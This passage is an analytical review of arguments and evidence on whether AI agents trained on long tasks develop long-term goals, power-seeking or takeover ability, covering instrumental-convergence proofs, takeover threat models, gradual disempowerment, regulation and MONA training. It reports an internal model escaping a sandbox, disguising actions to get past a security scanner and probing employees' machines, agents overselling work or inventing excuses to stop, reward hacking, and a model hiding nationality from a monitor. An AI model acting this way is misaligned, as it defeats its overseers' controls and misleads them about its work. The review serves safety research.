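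Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, because every set of desires that favours seizing computers over working has a mirror-image set that favours working. When there are more options or several choices in a row, the AI is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later.

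In one of Gallow's examples, an AI is offered a different prize each day until it takes one. With ten prizes, the AI takes the first only if it prefers that prize to all nine others, so it waits nine times out of ten. With two prizes, it waits only half the time. A longer series of choices gives the AI more reason to keep its options open.

This differs from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Playing has a one in six chance of killing the AI, but if it lives, it faces the same choice again. All else being equal, an AI with random desires would tend to play, because playing can lead to more choices. The biases can also conflict, since an action that opens up many later choices may leave more to chance. When a reader raised such a case, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

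Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. Of Bostrom's five items, only keeping one's goals unchanged gets clear support. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will very probably pick neither.

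The drug-screening AI wants resources if its horizon is long enough. This is compatible with Gallow, who assumes that how much an AI likes one possible world is unrelated to how much it likes any other. An AI like that might love a world with 100 finished batches and hate one with 101, so extra computers would be as likely to hurt as to help. The drug-screening AI, by contrast, always wants more batches. Companies train AI to do useful work, and much of that work is measured by quantity, so the resulting goals may well be more like the drug-screening AI's. But companies also train AI to refuse to steal, which makes resource-gathering less likely than in the simple model.

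### When taking power is easy

Clark replies to Gallow that we can see that shutdown is bad for some goals without knowing how likely various desires are. If a goal requires an AI to keep running for a while, shutting it down early makes the goal harder to achieve, whatever else the AI wants. Clark concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive. Without knowing its strength, we can't predict what the AI will do.

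In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) offers a more general defence. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, any agent that cares about the outcome at all will choose it and take at least a small risk to get it.

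Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so it may be impossible to tell which option gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets the agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which removes that risk entirely. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of getting it, compared with 11 percent under the first. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents will choose unless we know something about their goals.

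Instrumental convergence is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Nearly any goal would give the agent reason to seek that power, unless the agent was already well placed or would have to risk or give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney expects convergence to be much less useful in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things.

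The drug-screening model can illustrate Carlsmith's point that an AI would need little motive for an easy takeover, which in the model means that m is very high and p is close to 1. If takeover took 30 days, had a 99 percent chance of success and increased output a thousandfold, the AI would need a horizon of only about 30 days and 45 minutes for takeover to be worthwhile.

Such an AI might also find ways around its objections to particular methods. If it won't lie, it might find a plan that involves only deceptions it doesn't count as lying. Carlsmith thinks developers might still block most routes to power if they could reliably train an AI never to manipulate people, hack or take over. An AI that objects to human disempowerment itself would be harder to tempt, since every route leads to that outcome. Thorstad's objection therefore still has force when takeover is easy, but it has to depend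 on how much the AI minds disempowering humans.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if progress were extremely fast. He isn't certain, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have improved computer security and could help monitor the new one, and rival developers would have powerful systems too. In the model, these defences would lower p and lengthen k. They would also leave people relying on the other AI systems not to seek power themselves, together or separately.

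## Judging whether skill at long tasks brings long-term goals

The drug-screening AI had a built-in goal and time horizon. Real developers mostly train for performance, and nobody can directly measure how far ahead the resulting system's goals extend. Some researchers think a system can't become good at long tasks without acquiring the kind of goals that make AI dangerous. If they are right, every rise in task time horizon is also a reason to worry about the system's goals. Others think an AI could be good at long tasks without such goals, for example by running a six-month project with no goal beyond following its latest instructions.

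### Soares's argument from surprises

In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and claimed that these were more or less the same fact. The argument has four steps:

1. A long task in the real world brings surprises.
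2. Nobody can work out a response to every surprise in advance. Even a chess program can't hand over a complete list of moves before the game, because the opponent has too many possible replies. A biologist is worse off, since an odd result may change which experiments make sense.
3. A system that finishes the task must therefore deal with surprises as they come, and steer back towards the same target each time. If every obstacle sent it off after something new, it would seldom arrive.
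4. A system that reaches the same result from many starting points, past many obstacles, "wants" that result in a behavioural sense.

This is not a claim about feelings. Soares borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

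Soares further claims that the system, though it has to want something, need not want what its developers trained it to pursue. He admits to giving this claim even less support. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. An AI might similarly come out of training with a mix of goals that happened to go along with success in training. If its developers tried to shut it down, they would be another obstacle to those goals.

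The four steps are persuasive about planning ability and execution coherence, which a long task requires, but they don't show how far into the future the system's goals extend. By Soares's definition, an assistant that rebooks a trip around a strike, a cancelled flight and a full hotel "wants" the trip to happen. It needn't care about anything after the trip, just as the builder loses interest in a house once it is sold. The danger comes from the further claim that the system has long-term goals, and evolution is only an analogy for how training works.

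### Christiano's reply and Kokotajlo's defence

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. If someone asks a language model how to achieve a result, the model will suggest ways around the obstacles, and if they connect it to the right tools, it will often achieve the result. So it wants the result in Soares's sense. But the user can change what it wants by typing a different request. The arguments for catastrophe require goals that people can't control this way and that give the AI a reason to undermine people's tests and safety measures.

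Christiano agreed that more capable systems were more likely to have such goals, but didn't think that long tasks were the main cause. A system that earns high reward in many different situations may come to pursue reward itself, or something that reliably accompanied reward during training, even if its tasks are short. If Christiano is right, a forecaster learns more from how a developer rewards a system than from the length of the tasks it can finish.

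Another commenter described how a long project could succeed even if the AI working on it had no long-term goal. Suppose the project takes six months, and a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how much it seems to help. Training on these ratings teaches the AI to do what reviewers approve of. The reviewers keep the project's long-term goal in mind, much as a manager does for employees who care only about this week's assignments. The commenter conceded that such an AI might perform worse than one trained on final results. This argument would also be less reassuring if agents came to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, and less from imitating people or from engineers' instructions.

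Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended Soares by arguing that language models running in a loop already wanted things to some extent, and that later systems would do so more. He saw whether people could see and control those wants as a separate question for later. He agreed that humanity would be in fairly good shape if advanced systems kept reasoning in text that people could read and trust, but doubted that they would still do so after a lot of reinforcement learning.

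This defence saves the argument but weakens it. If wanting includes wanting whatever the prompt asks for, then progress on long tasks does show that AI wants more, but only in a sense that needn't worry anybody. Any cause for worry has to come from the answer to the separate question, which Kokotajlo and his opponents largely agree depends on how developers train the systems.

Some commenters in the discussion also tried to devise a test. One gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. The commenter was 85 percent confident that, if this happened, an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it, with no general goals that persisted from one situation to the next. But nobody settled how to measure "tool-like", and someone replied that this was almost the whole disagreement.

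Soares's side had the same trouble. Christiano asked for a task that AI could not do without wanting things, and suspected that Soares would still be making the argument after AI had sped up research tenfold. Another participant offered a test that Soares had suggested elsewhere, which was to train a model on nothing written after 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it invents the indirect ways of specifying human values that researchers have thought of since. Passing this test would show that a model is an impressive thinker, but it wouldn't show what the model wants.

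### Barak and Edelman's case for short-term AI

Even if some AI systems acquire long-term goals, people might still be able to compete with them by using AI that has no such goals. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argued that people would lose control only if AI with long-term goals were far more powerful than AI without them. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubted that the second would have much of an advantage.

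They call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a scientific paper. A goal is long-term if it needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until somebody has carried it out, such as a plan to raise a company's value over ten years. The number of hours worked matters less to this distinction.

They doubt the all-AI firm partly because the world is hard to predict. Better weather models improve tomorrow's forecast a lot but next month's very little. Beyond some point the smartest forecaster does no better than a simple rule, so extra intelligence stops helping. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future heads of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2. If raw intelligence were what made people good at strategy, they argue, the smartest people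 would be running companies.

The test scores are weak support because the people making bigger strategic decisions did score higher. In the same data, heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only about 0.4 above average. A critic of the essay also questioned the comparison with weather, which varies within limits, while wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time. Someone who can't predict next year's events can still prepare for them by accumulating wealth and technology.

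Their other main reason is that an agent trained on long tasks may rarely earn a reward to learn from. Suppose it gets a reward only if it completes the whole task, and has a 1 percent chance at every step of making a mistake it can't recover from. It will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to be able to build powerful AI with short-term training objectives, and saw no reason for long-term goals to emerge unless they helped with those objectives.

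They give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward for each module that passes its tests, and later gets to write the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for that task, and collect easy rewards from then on. They argue that it won't, because training taught it to do well on each task separately, not to maximise its total reward. GPT-3, an early language model, behaved as this suggests. Text that repeats "blah" forever soon becomes very easy to predict, so a model maximising its total prediction score would benefit from repeating it. GPT-3 didn't do this, because developers had trained it to predict each next piece of human-written text.

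### How the case fares now

The obstacle to training on long tasks has turned out to be smaller than the essay suggested, because a language model that has learned from human writing starts out fairly competent. If its chance of a fatal mistake is 0.1 percent per step instead of 1 percent, it will complete the 1,000-step task about 37 percent of the time, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from.

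Researchers are also finding ways for agents to learn more from each attempt. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes a more efficient way to train agents on tasks with few rewards, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) uses hindsight about an attempt to make the learning signal steadier. *KLong* (2026) introduces an open-source agent for tasks too long to fit within the usual limits on text and time. The agent did much better than strong competitors on very long tasks, and the improvement carried over to other coding work.

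Finishing longer tasks doesn't refute Barak and Edelman's central claim, though. A month-long software project that ends with the program passing its tests is still short-term work in their sense, and they expected AI engineers to excel at it. To refute the claim, an AI would have to beat people with good AI assistants at strategy. Their reassurance about goals has weakened, however. They argued that a long-term goal won't reliably emerge unless it is connected with the training objective. That rules out many goals when the objective covers minutes, but training on days of work rewards goals that extend over days.

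Short-term training might also lengthen goals less directly. A commenter on the essay imagined a firm that trains an AI programmer on whether its code appears to work. This training favours an AI that hides faults, for instance by tampering with logs. Weeks later the firm learns of the problem from its customers and adds the cover-up to the training data as an example of what not to do. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or training may select an AI with a longer-term goal than anyone intended, one that looks weeks ahead and tampers only where nobody will find out.

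The commenter guessed that tampering had a 40 percent chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept to roughly the methods of the time. Edelman replied that an AI that deceives its owner is like a dishonest accountant, in that the firm suffers much of the harm itself and so has good reason to deal with the cause. This is plausible when the firm eventually discovers the deception, but the worrying case is deception it never discovers.

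### Whether failures on long tasks look like pursuit of a goal

If long tasks gave AI systems unintended goals, their failures should lean in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the failures are. They borrowed a standard piece of statistics that splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a system's average behaviour lies from the correct result, so a model that gives the same wrong answer thirty times has high bias. Variance is how much the system's behaviour changes between attempts, and it is high when a model gives a different answer nearly every time. The share of the total error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

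They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to things like its own survival. In every setting, error-incoherence or a related measure of variation rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

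Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The two groups had similar scores, but the longer attempts varied much more. Another reader suggested that this might come from the questions themselves, because longer reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible.

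Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter result was very noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

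In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM replied that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objected to the measure, because it would count a rock as perfectly coherent and a nearly perfect system whose few errors were random as extremely incoherent.

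A small calculation shows how serious this is. Take a coding task with one test, score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the share of attempts that pass. The average squared error is 1 − p. Of this, (1 − p)² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so error-incoherence is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

An agent that passes 90 percent of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes 10 percent of the time has 0.1. On a task like this, the better agent always looks more incoherent. The comparison of long and short attempts largely avoids this problem because the two groups had such similar scores, so it is better evidence than the comparison of large and small models.

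Even so, the study is only weak evidence about goals. The small models in the imitation experiment consistently missed their target because they lacked the ability to reach it, and RobertM points out that this is quite different from aiming at something else. An AI that hid its real goal by answering every question correctly would add nothing to either kind of error. The study also compares separate attempts, so an agent could have high variance between attempts but good execution coherence within each if it chose a different approach each time and stuck to it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

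In a reply to RobertM, the researchers accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. In the revised paper, they use the term "error-incoherence" but keep the conclusion about accidents. As a qualification, they write that they believe the training objective in these tasks was much the same as the intended one. Where developers reward the wrong thing, they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

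The inconsistency may also be temporary. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias didn't change. An agent can't average over repeated attempts at an action like sending an email, but it can check its work before acting, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make agents more reliable. The study is therefore reasonable evidence of how 2025 models failed at hard problems, but poor evidence about the goals of systems that seldom fail.

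### What agents trained on long tasks have done

OpenAI built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, and in 2026 it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model also misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

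In one case, staff gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model followed the challenge's own instructions, which told participants to submit results to a public website. It was running in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to prevent such outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission.

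In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner. It disclosed this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

These incidents strongly support the first four steps of Soares's argument. The model that was better at long tasks also kept working around obstacles, including ones people had put there on purpose. The incidents give much less support to the claim about unintended goals. In the sandbox case the model was doing what the challenge asked, and in the other case it was trying to get the answer by cheating. Neither incident shows it preparing for anything beyond the task, and a system with a secret long-term plan would be unlikely to explain to the user how it was evading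 security.

OpenAI found that its models got worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and that training the model to retain them kept it better behaved for longer. This suggests that some of the misbehavior came from losing track of the rules. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally. When agents shorten their record of earlier work to make room for more, constraints can silently disappear. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it had also added closer monitoring, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training alone.

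One of the minor incidents is harder to classify. When a computing resource went missing, the model began looking around its owner's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI could see no good reason for this. It may have been a clumsy search for the missing resource, but an agent gathering power would also seek access that its task doesn't need.

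Other agents have failed in nearly the opposite way. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes agents that oversell their work or make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. This fits Christiano's account better than Soares's, because an agent determined to complete its task would not stop early, while one that had learned to make its work look complete might.

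Gaming the grading can be harmful even when the goal behind it is short-term. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models which learned to cheat for reward in realistic training went on to misbehave badly in other ways. Hubinger doesn't regard this as the hardest form of the problem, because people could still easily detect the misbehaviour.

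### How long the training tasks are

Hubinger worries more about large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks such as running a business for profit over a long period, which nobody had done much of by late 2025. In Hubinger's view, small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character that the model has already learned from human text, but large amounts on these tasks would select for agents that pursue their own long-term goals, because gaining resources and influence helps with the tasks. Most such agents would then have a reason to behave well in training to keep their goals, as in Ngo and colleagues' account.

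In early 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of being a catastrophic problem, higher than for either of the other routes to misaligned goals he considered. If he is right, the absence of long-term goals in earlier agents was weak evidence about later ones, because the training that would produce such goals had barely begun.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on advanced AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he expected developers to run reinforcement learning over horizons of a week or a month at most. The natural prediction is then that the AI will grab whatever reward it can within that time. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. Shah accepts that short-term goals might generalise into long-term ones, but doesn't think we should expect this by default.

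A one-week goal is less reassuring if an AI could gain power quickly. In the drug-screening model, a one-week horizon rules out the thirty-day takeovers but not the one-day takeover.

Shah's prediction also depends on how long a stretch of work a model's training rewarded, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI writes that long-running models may act for days or even weeks, but running time is a different measure, and OpenAI doesn't give the length rewarded in training. That length matters more for predicting a model's goals than any score on a long task.

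### Experiments that could separate the two views

Researchers could turn Barak and Edelman's AI programmer into an experiment by training agents on separate tasks, giving them a way to leave files for later, and letting them write some of the tests for their own future work. No reward would carry over from one task to the next. The researchers would look for agents that accept a lower reward now to make later tasks easier. If agents trained on longer tasks did this more often, training on long tasks would be extending their goals beyond what training rewards. If agents gave up reward only when they could earn it back within the same task, Shah's prediction would have passed a fair test.

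The experiment requires agents with some memory, which many agents still lack. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* describes deployed agents as working through one stretch of text and then stopping until a person decides to restart them.

Researchers could test whether skill itself produces long-term goals by training two agents to the same level on the same long tasks, one on final results and the other on a person's hourly ratings. If long-term goals come with the ability, as Soares holds, both agents should show them. If they come from rewarding distant results, as Hubinger's account suggests, the agent trained on hourly ratings should show fewer. Researchers would also learn how much performance developers give up by using the ratings.

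Researchers could test Christiano's point about prompts by giving one agent opposite assignments, such as raising a product's sales in one run and lowering them in another. If the prompt controls the goal, the agent's efforts should reverse. Extra computers and passwords would help with both jobs, so collecting them each time would be weak evidence that the agent has a goal beyond the prompt. Keeping them after the job was over, or resisting handing them back, would be stronger evidence.

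Researchers could also adapt the method of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which measures how far each answer is from the correct one. They would instead check whether an agent's unwanted actions tend to push towards the same result across hundreds of unrelated tasks. Unlike random mistakes, which should mostly cancel out, the effects of a persistent goal should add up.

An agent that recognised any of these experiments as a test could behave well to pass it, and Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising tests. He proposes deliberately training small-scale examples of the problem, so that researchers know what to look for, and examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Until those methods are reliable, we would learn much more from catching an agent that trades present reward for later power than from failing to catch one.

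## Checking whether catastrophe could come without a long-term planner

If those experiments showed that AI agents almost never acquire long-term goals, the argument so far would be much weaker, but it may not be the only argument for catastrophe. People sometimes call long-horizon planning a precondition for AI catastrophe. We can test that claim by looking for ways humanity could permanently lose power even though no AI plans far ahead.

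### People supply the plan

An AI that is very good at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it forgot each job as soon as it finished, because the people using it could decide whom to attack, when to wait and how to hide. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own, and its makers spent years on planning and intelligence work. An ambitious general with far more capable software might use it to take over a country, and then others.

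This route needs only the first of Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capability. People provide the planning and the strategic awareness, and their ambition takes the place of a flaw in the AI's objectives. Making AI do what its users intend wouldn't help, because the general wants a perfectly obedient AI.

It is harder to see why the loss of power would be permanent, since dictators die and their officers plot against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police and armies, and that those people can refuse orders. AI police and soldiers would remove that check. But people plotting to seize power would still have to recruit and talk to each other, which their opponents could detect, and a few people can direct only so many AI systems. An AI that could plan for itself would reduce both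 problems, and could keep the regime going after its founder died. Long-horizon planning isn't necessary for this route, but it would make success more likely.

### The AI needs only a few days

In the drug-screening model, an AI that could take over other people's computers in one day needed a goal time horizon of only three days. An AI that fast could therefore seize power without a long goal time horizon. The rest of Carlsmith's argument is unchanged, so the AI must still make plans, understand power and prefer seizing it to doing its job.

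An AI attempting a one-day takeover may still have to plan a long way ahead, because the takeover could involve thousands of steps, with defenders responding throughout. Planning is long-horizon when it covers many steps, however little time they take, so this route requires long-horizon planning even though it doesn't require distant goals. It would therefore be reassuring if AI systems kept losing track of their plans after a few hundred steps, but not if we learned only that their goals extended just a few days ahead.

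Software can copy itself in seconds, but a factory takes months to build, so an AI that needed one would need a goal that extended months ahead. If an AI with only short-term goals gave up its power after using it, the loss would be permanent only if the damage couldn't be repaired, for instance because the AI had killed the people who could have rebuilt what it destroyed.

### A group plans although no member does

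In Carlsmith's example of an automated company, the designers want the programs to plan together. Carlsmith adds that simpler systems might also start to act like an agent through interactions nobody anticipated.

In this route, the planner is an arrangement of parts rather than a single AI. Carlsmith's other premises still apply to the whole arrangement. The example shows that catastrophe doesn't require one model that plans over long horizons, but it doesn't show that catastrophe could happen without any long-horizon planning.

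If each program in the company can only complete tasks that take an expert up to an hour, testing the programs separately would suggest a task time horizon of one hour, even if the company as a whole were carrying out a ten-year strategy.

### Nobody plans, and people lose influence anyway

Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a sudden loss of human power was unlikely. According to the passages that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he expected machine learning to make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. For example, a school system might use AI to raise test scores while its pupils learned less. Christiano also thought training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown, so his account does include some power-seeking.

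Kulveit and colleagues leave the long-term planner out of their argument. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for human work has accounted for about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gives them reasons to educate their citizens and grant them rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

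If AI became better and cheaper than people at almost every job, these reasons would weaken. A firm that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't, even if its managers valued human control. As wages fell, people would have less influence as consumers. Firms that had replaced their workers could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay comfortable but no longer control anything important, while in the worse one they can't afford land, energy or food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to unmet basic needs, and notes that no single agent or defining event causes it.

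Gradual disempowerment does not need Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. Competition between firms and between states could do the damage even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. But the AI must still be able to do nearly all the work people do, including running companies and research programmes over many years. For that, firms would need either AI with long-horizon planning or a way to build long jobs out of short ones. A rising task time horizon is therefore evidence about gradual disempowerment as well, whatever goals the systems have.

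*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better at some essential work, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

### Whether people would notice and correct the problem

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because he finds it hard to see how other AI failures would become an existential catastrophe. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. Similarly, an AI that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people take that power away. Carlsmith therefore expects people to notice, contain and correct the harm.

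That is a good reply when a single system goes wrong, as with the AI that neglects a town's electricity supply. It is less convincing for gradual disempowerment, because people might not notice human influence declining if the economy was growing fast, crime was falling and public services were improving. They could still find out if they looked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy AI accounts for, how many major business decisions it makes and how complicated new laws have become.

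Correcting the problem would be harder than noticing it. The AI systems might not resist, but their owners could. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes, and firms that profited from replacing workers could do the same with better tools. A country that held back might fall behind its rivals. Strikes, boycotts, votes and protests would lose force as employers and governments came to need people less.

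Some remedies would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Owning shares might not protect them for long either. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Millidge (2025), give the example of England's landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich but lost power to entrepreneurs.

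Carlsmith is right that people would face no cunning opponent on this route, but his reply also requires that the people who could correct the problem want to. The history of tobacco supports both sides, since many governments did eventually restrict smoking. A slow process leaves time for correction, and people would have AI to help them understand what was happening. But they would have to act while governments and employers still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Carlsmith, writing before their paper, said he would feel substantially better if AI systems reliably did what their designers intended. He disagreed that the interaction of many people with many AI systems should be the main concern.

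It is therefore too strong to call long-horizon planning a "precondition" for catastrophe. Such planning is close to essential for an AI takeover, but people could lose power to other people, or through competition, without an AI that plans far ahead. An estimate of the total risk has to include those routes separately.

### Banning capable long-term planners

If long-horizon planning is nearly essential to one major route to catastrophe, people could try to withhold that ability from AI systems. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed that the law should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, were among the co-authors.

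Explaining the proposal on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Michael Cohen defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent that tries to maximise its long-term reward. People can withhold the reward, so a capable enough agent has reason to seize control of whatever delivers it, and then to remove anyone who might interfere. The chance of interference never falls to zero, so the agent would always have a use for more resources.

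Cohen and colleagues don't think testing can solve this. Giving a capable agent a real opportunity to escape is dangerous because the agent may take it. A fake opportunity works only if the agent believes it is real. Cohen expects that such tests could work for years on the best available systems and then fail on the first one that can recognise them.

This argument supports caution but doesn't prove that long-term planners would be hostile. Cohen accepts that some would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says that nobody yet knows how to make a safe one. His account assumes that the agent cares about reward over a long period. If Shah is right about shorter goals, the incentive would be weaker.

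To enforce a ban, regulators would need a measurable proxy for ability. Cohen suggests a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the computing power needed to train an agent with them. Models below that level would be exempt. Systems that purely imitate people would also be exempt, because Cohen thinks they would be little better at pursuing a goal than the people they imitate. In 2024 he called chatbots a hybrid, technically reinforcement learners but capable mainly because they imitate human text. The more reinforcement learning developers add, the harder it becomes to claim the exemption for imitators.

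Cohen admits that a ban would catch some harmless systems. A limit on training computation could also miss dangerous ones, because a model can perform better by using more computation while it works on a task. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

Even a well-enforced ban on AI systems that plan over long periods would not block every route to catastrophe. It would do little about a general who used short-sighted AI, and an agent with a three-day goal might fall outside the ban's definition of a long-term planner. The ban could slow gradual disempowerment by keeping people in jobs that require long-range planning, as long as firms found no way to break those jobs into short tasks.

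### Training an AI to look one step ahead

A less drastic option is to let AI do long tasks but remove the reward for planning them in ways that people can't follow. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a method for this called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. They designed it to prevent multi-step cheating, where several actions together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone.

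In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with a judgement by an overseer:

reward now + approval.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still take part in a long project, but the foresight comes from the overseer. This is close to rating an AI's work hour by hour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this rule, an agent has no incentive to influence its own later rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

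In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9, and the code then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the easy ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards the first step only for the tests' own score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the second step easier. The real results followed this pattern. Ordinary training led to easy tests and high rewards, but the code did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

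The second experiment was about hidden reasoning. A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but was suspicious of an English teacher's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score.

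In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained in the ordinary way still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the hiding.

The third experiment used a simple simulated grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead cheated by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to plan, and found that longer horizons made cheating more likely. When they made the overseer's advice less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they could still find a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

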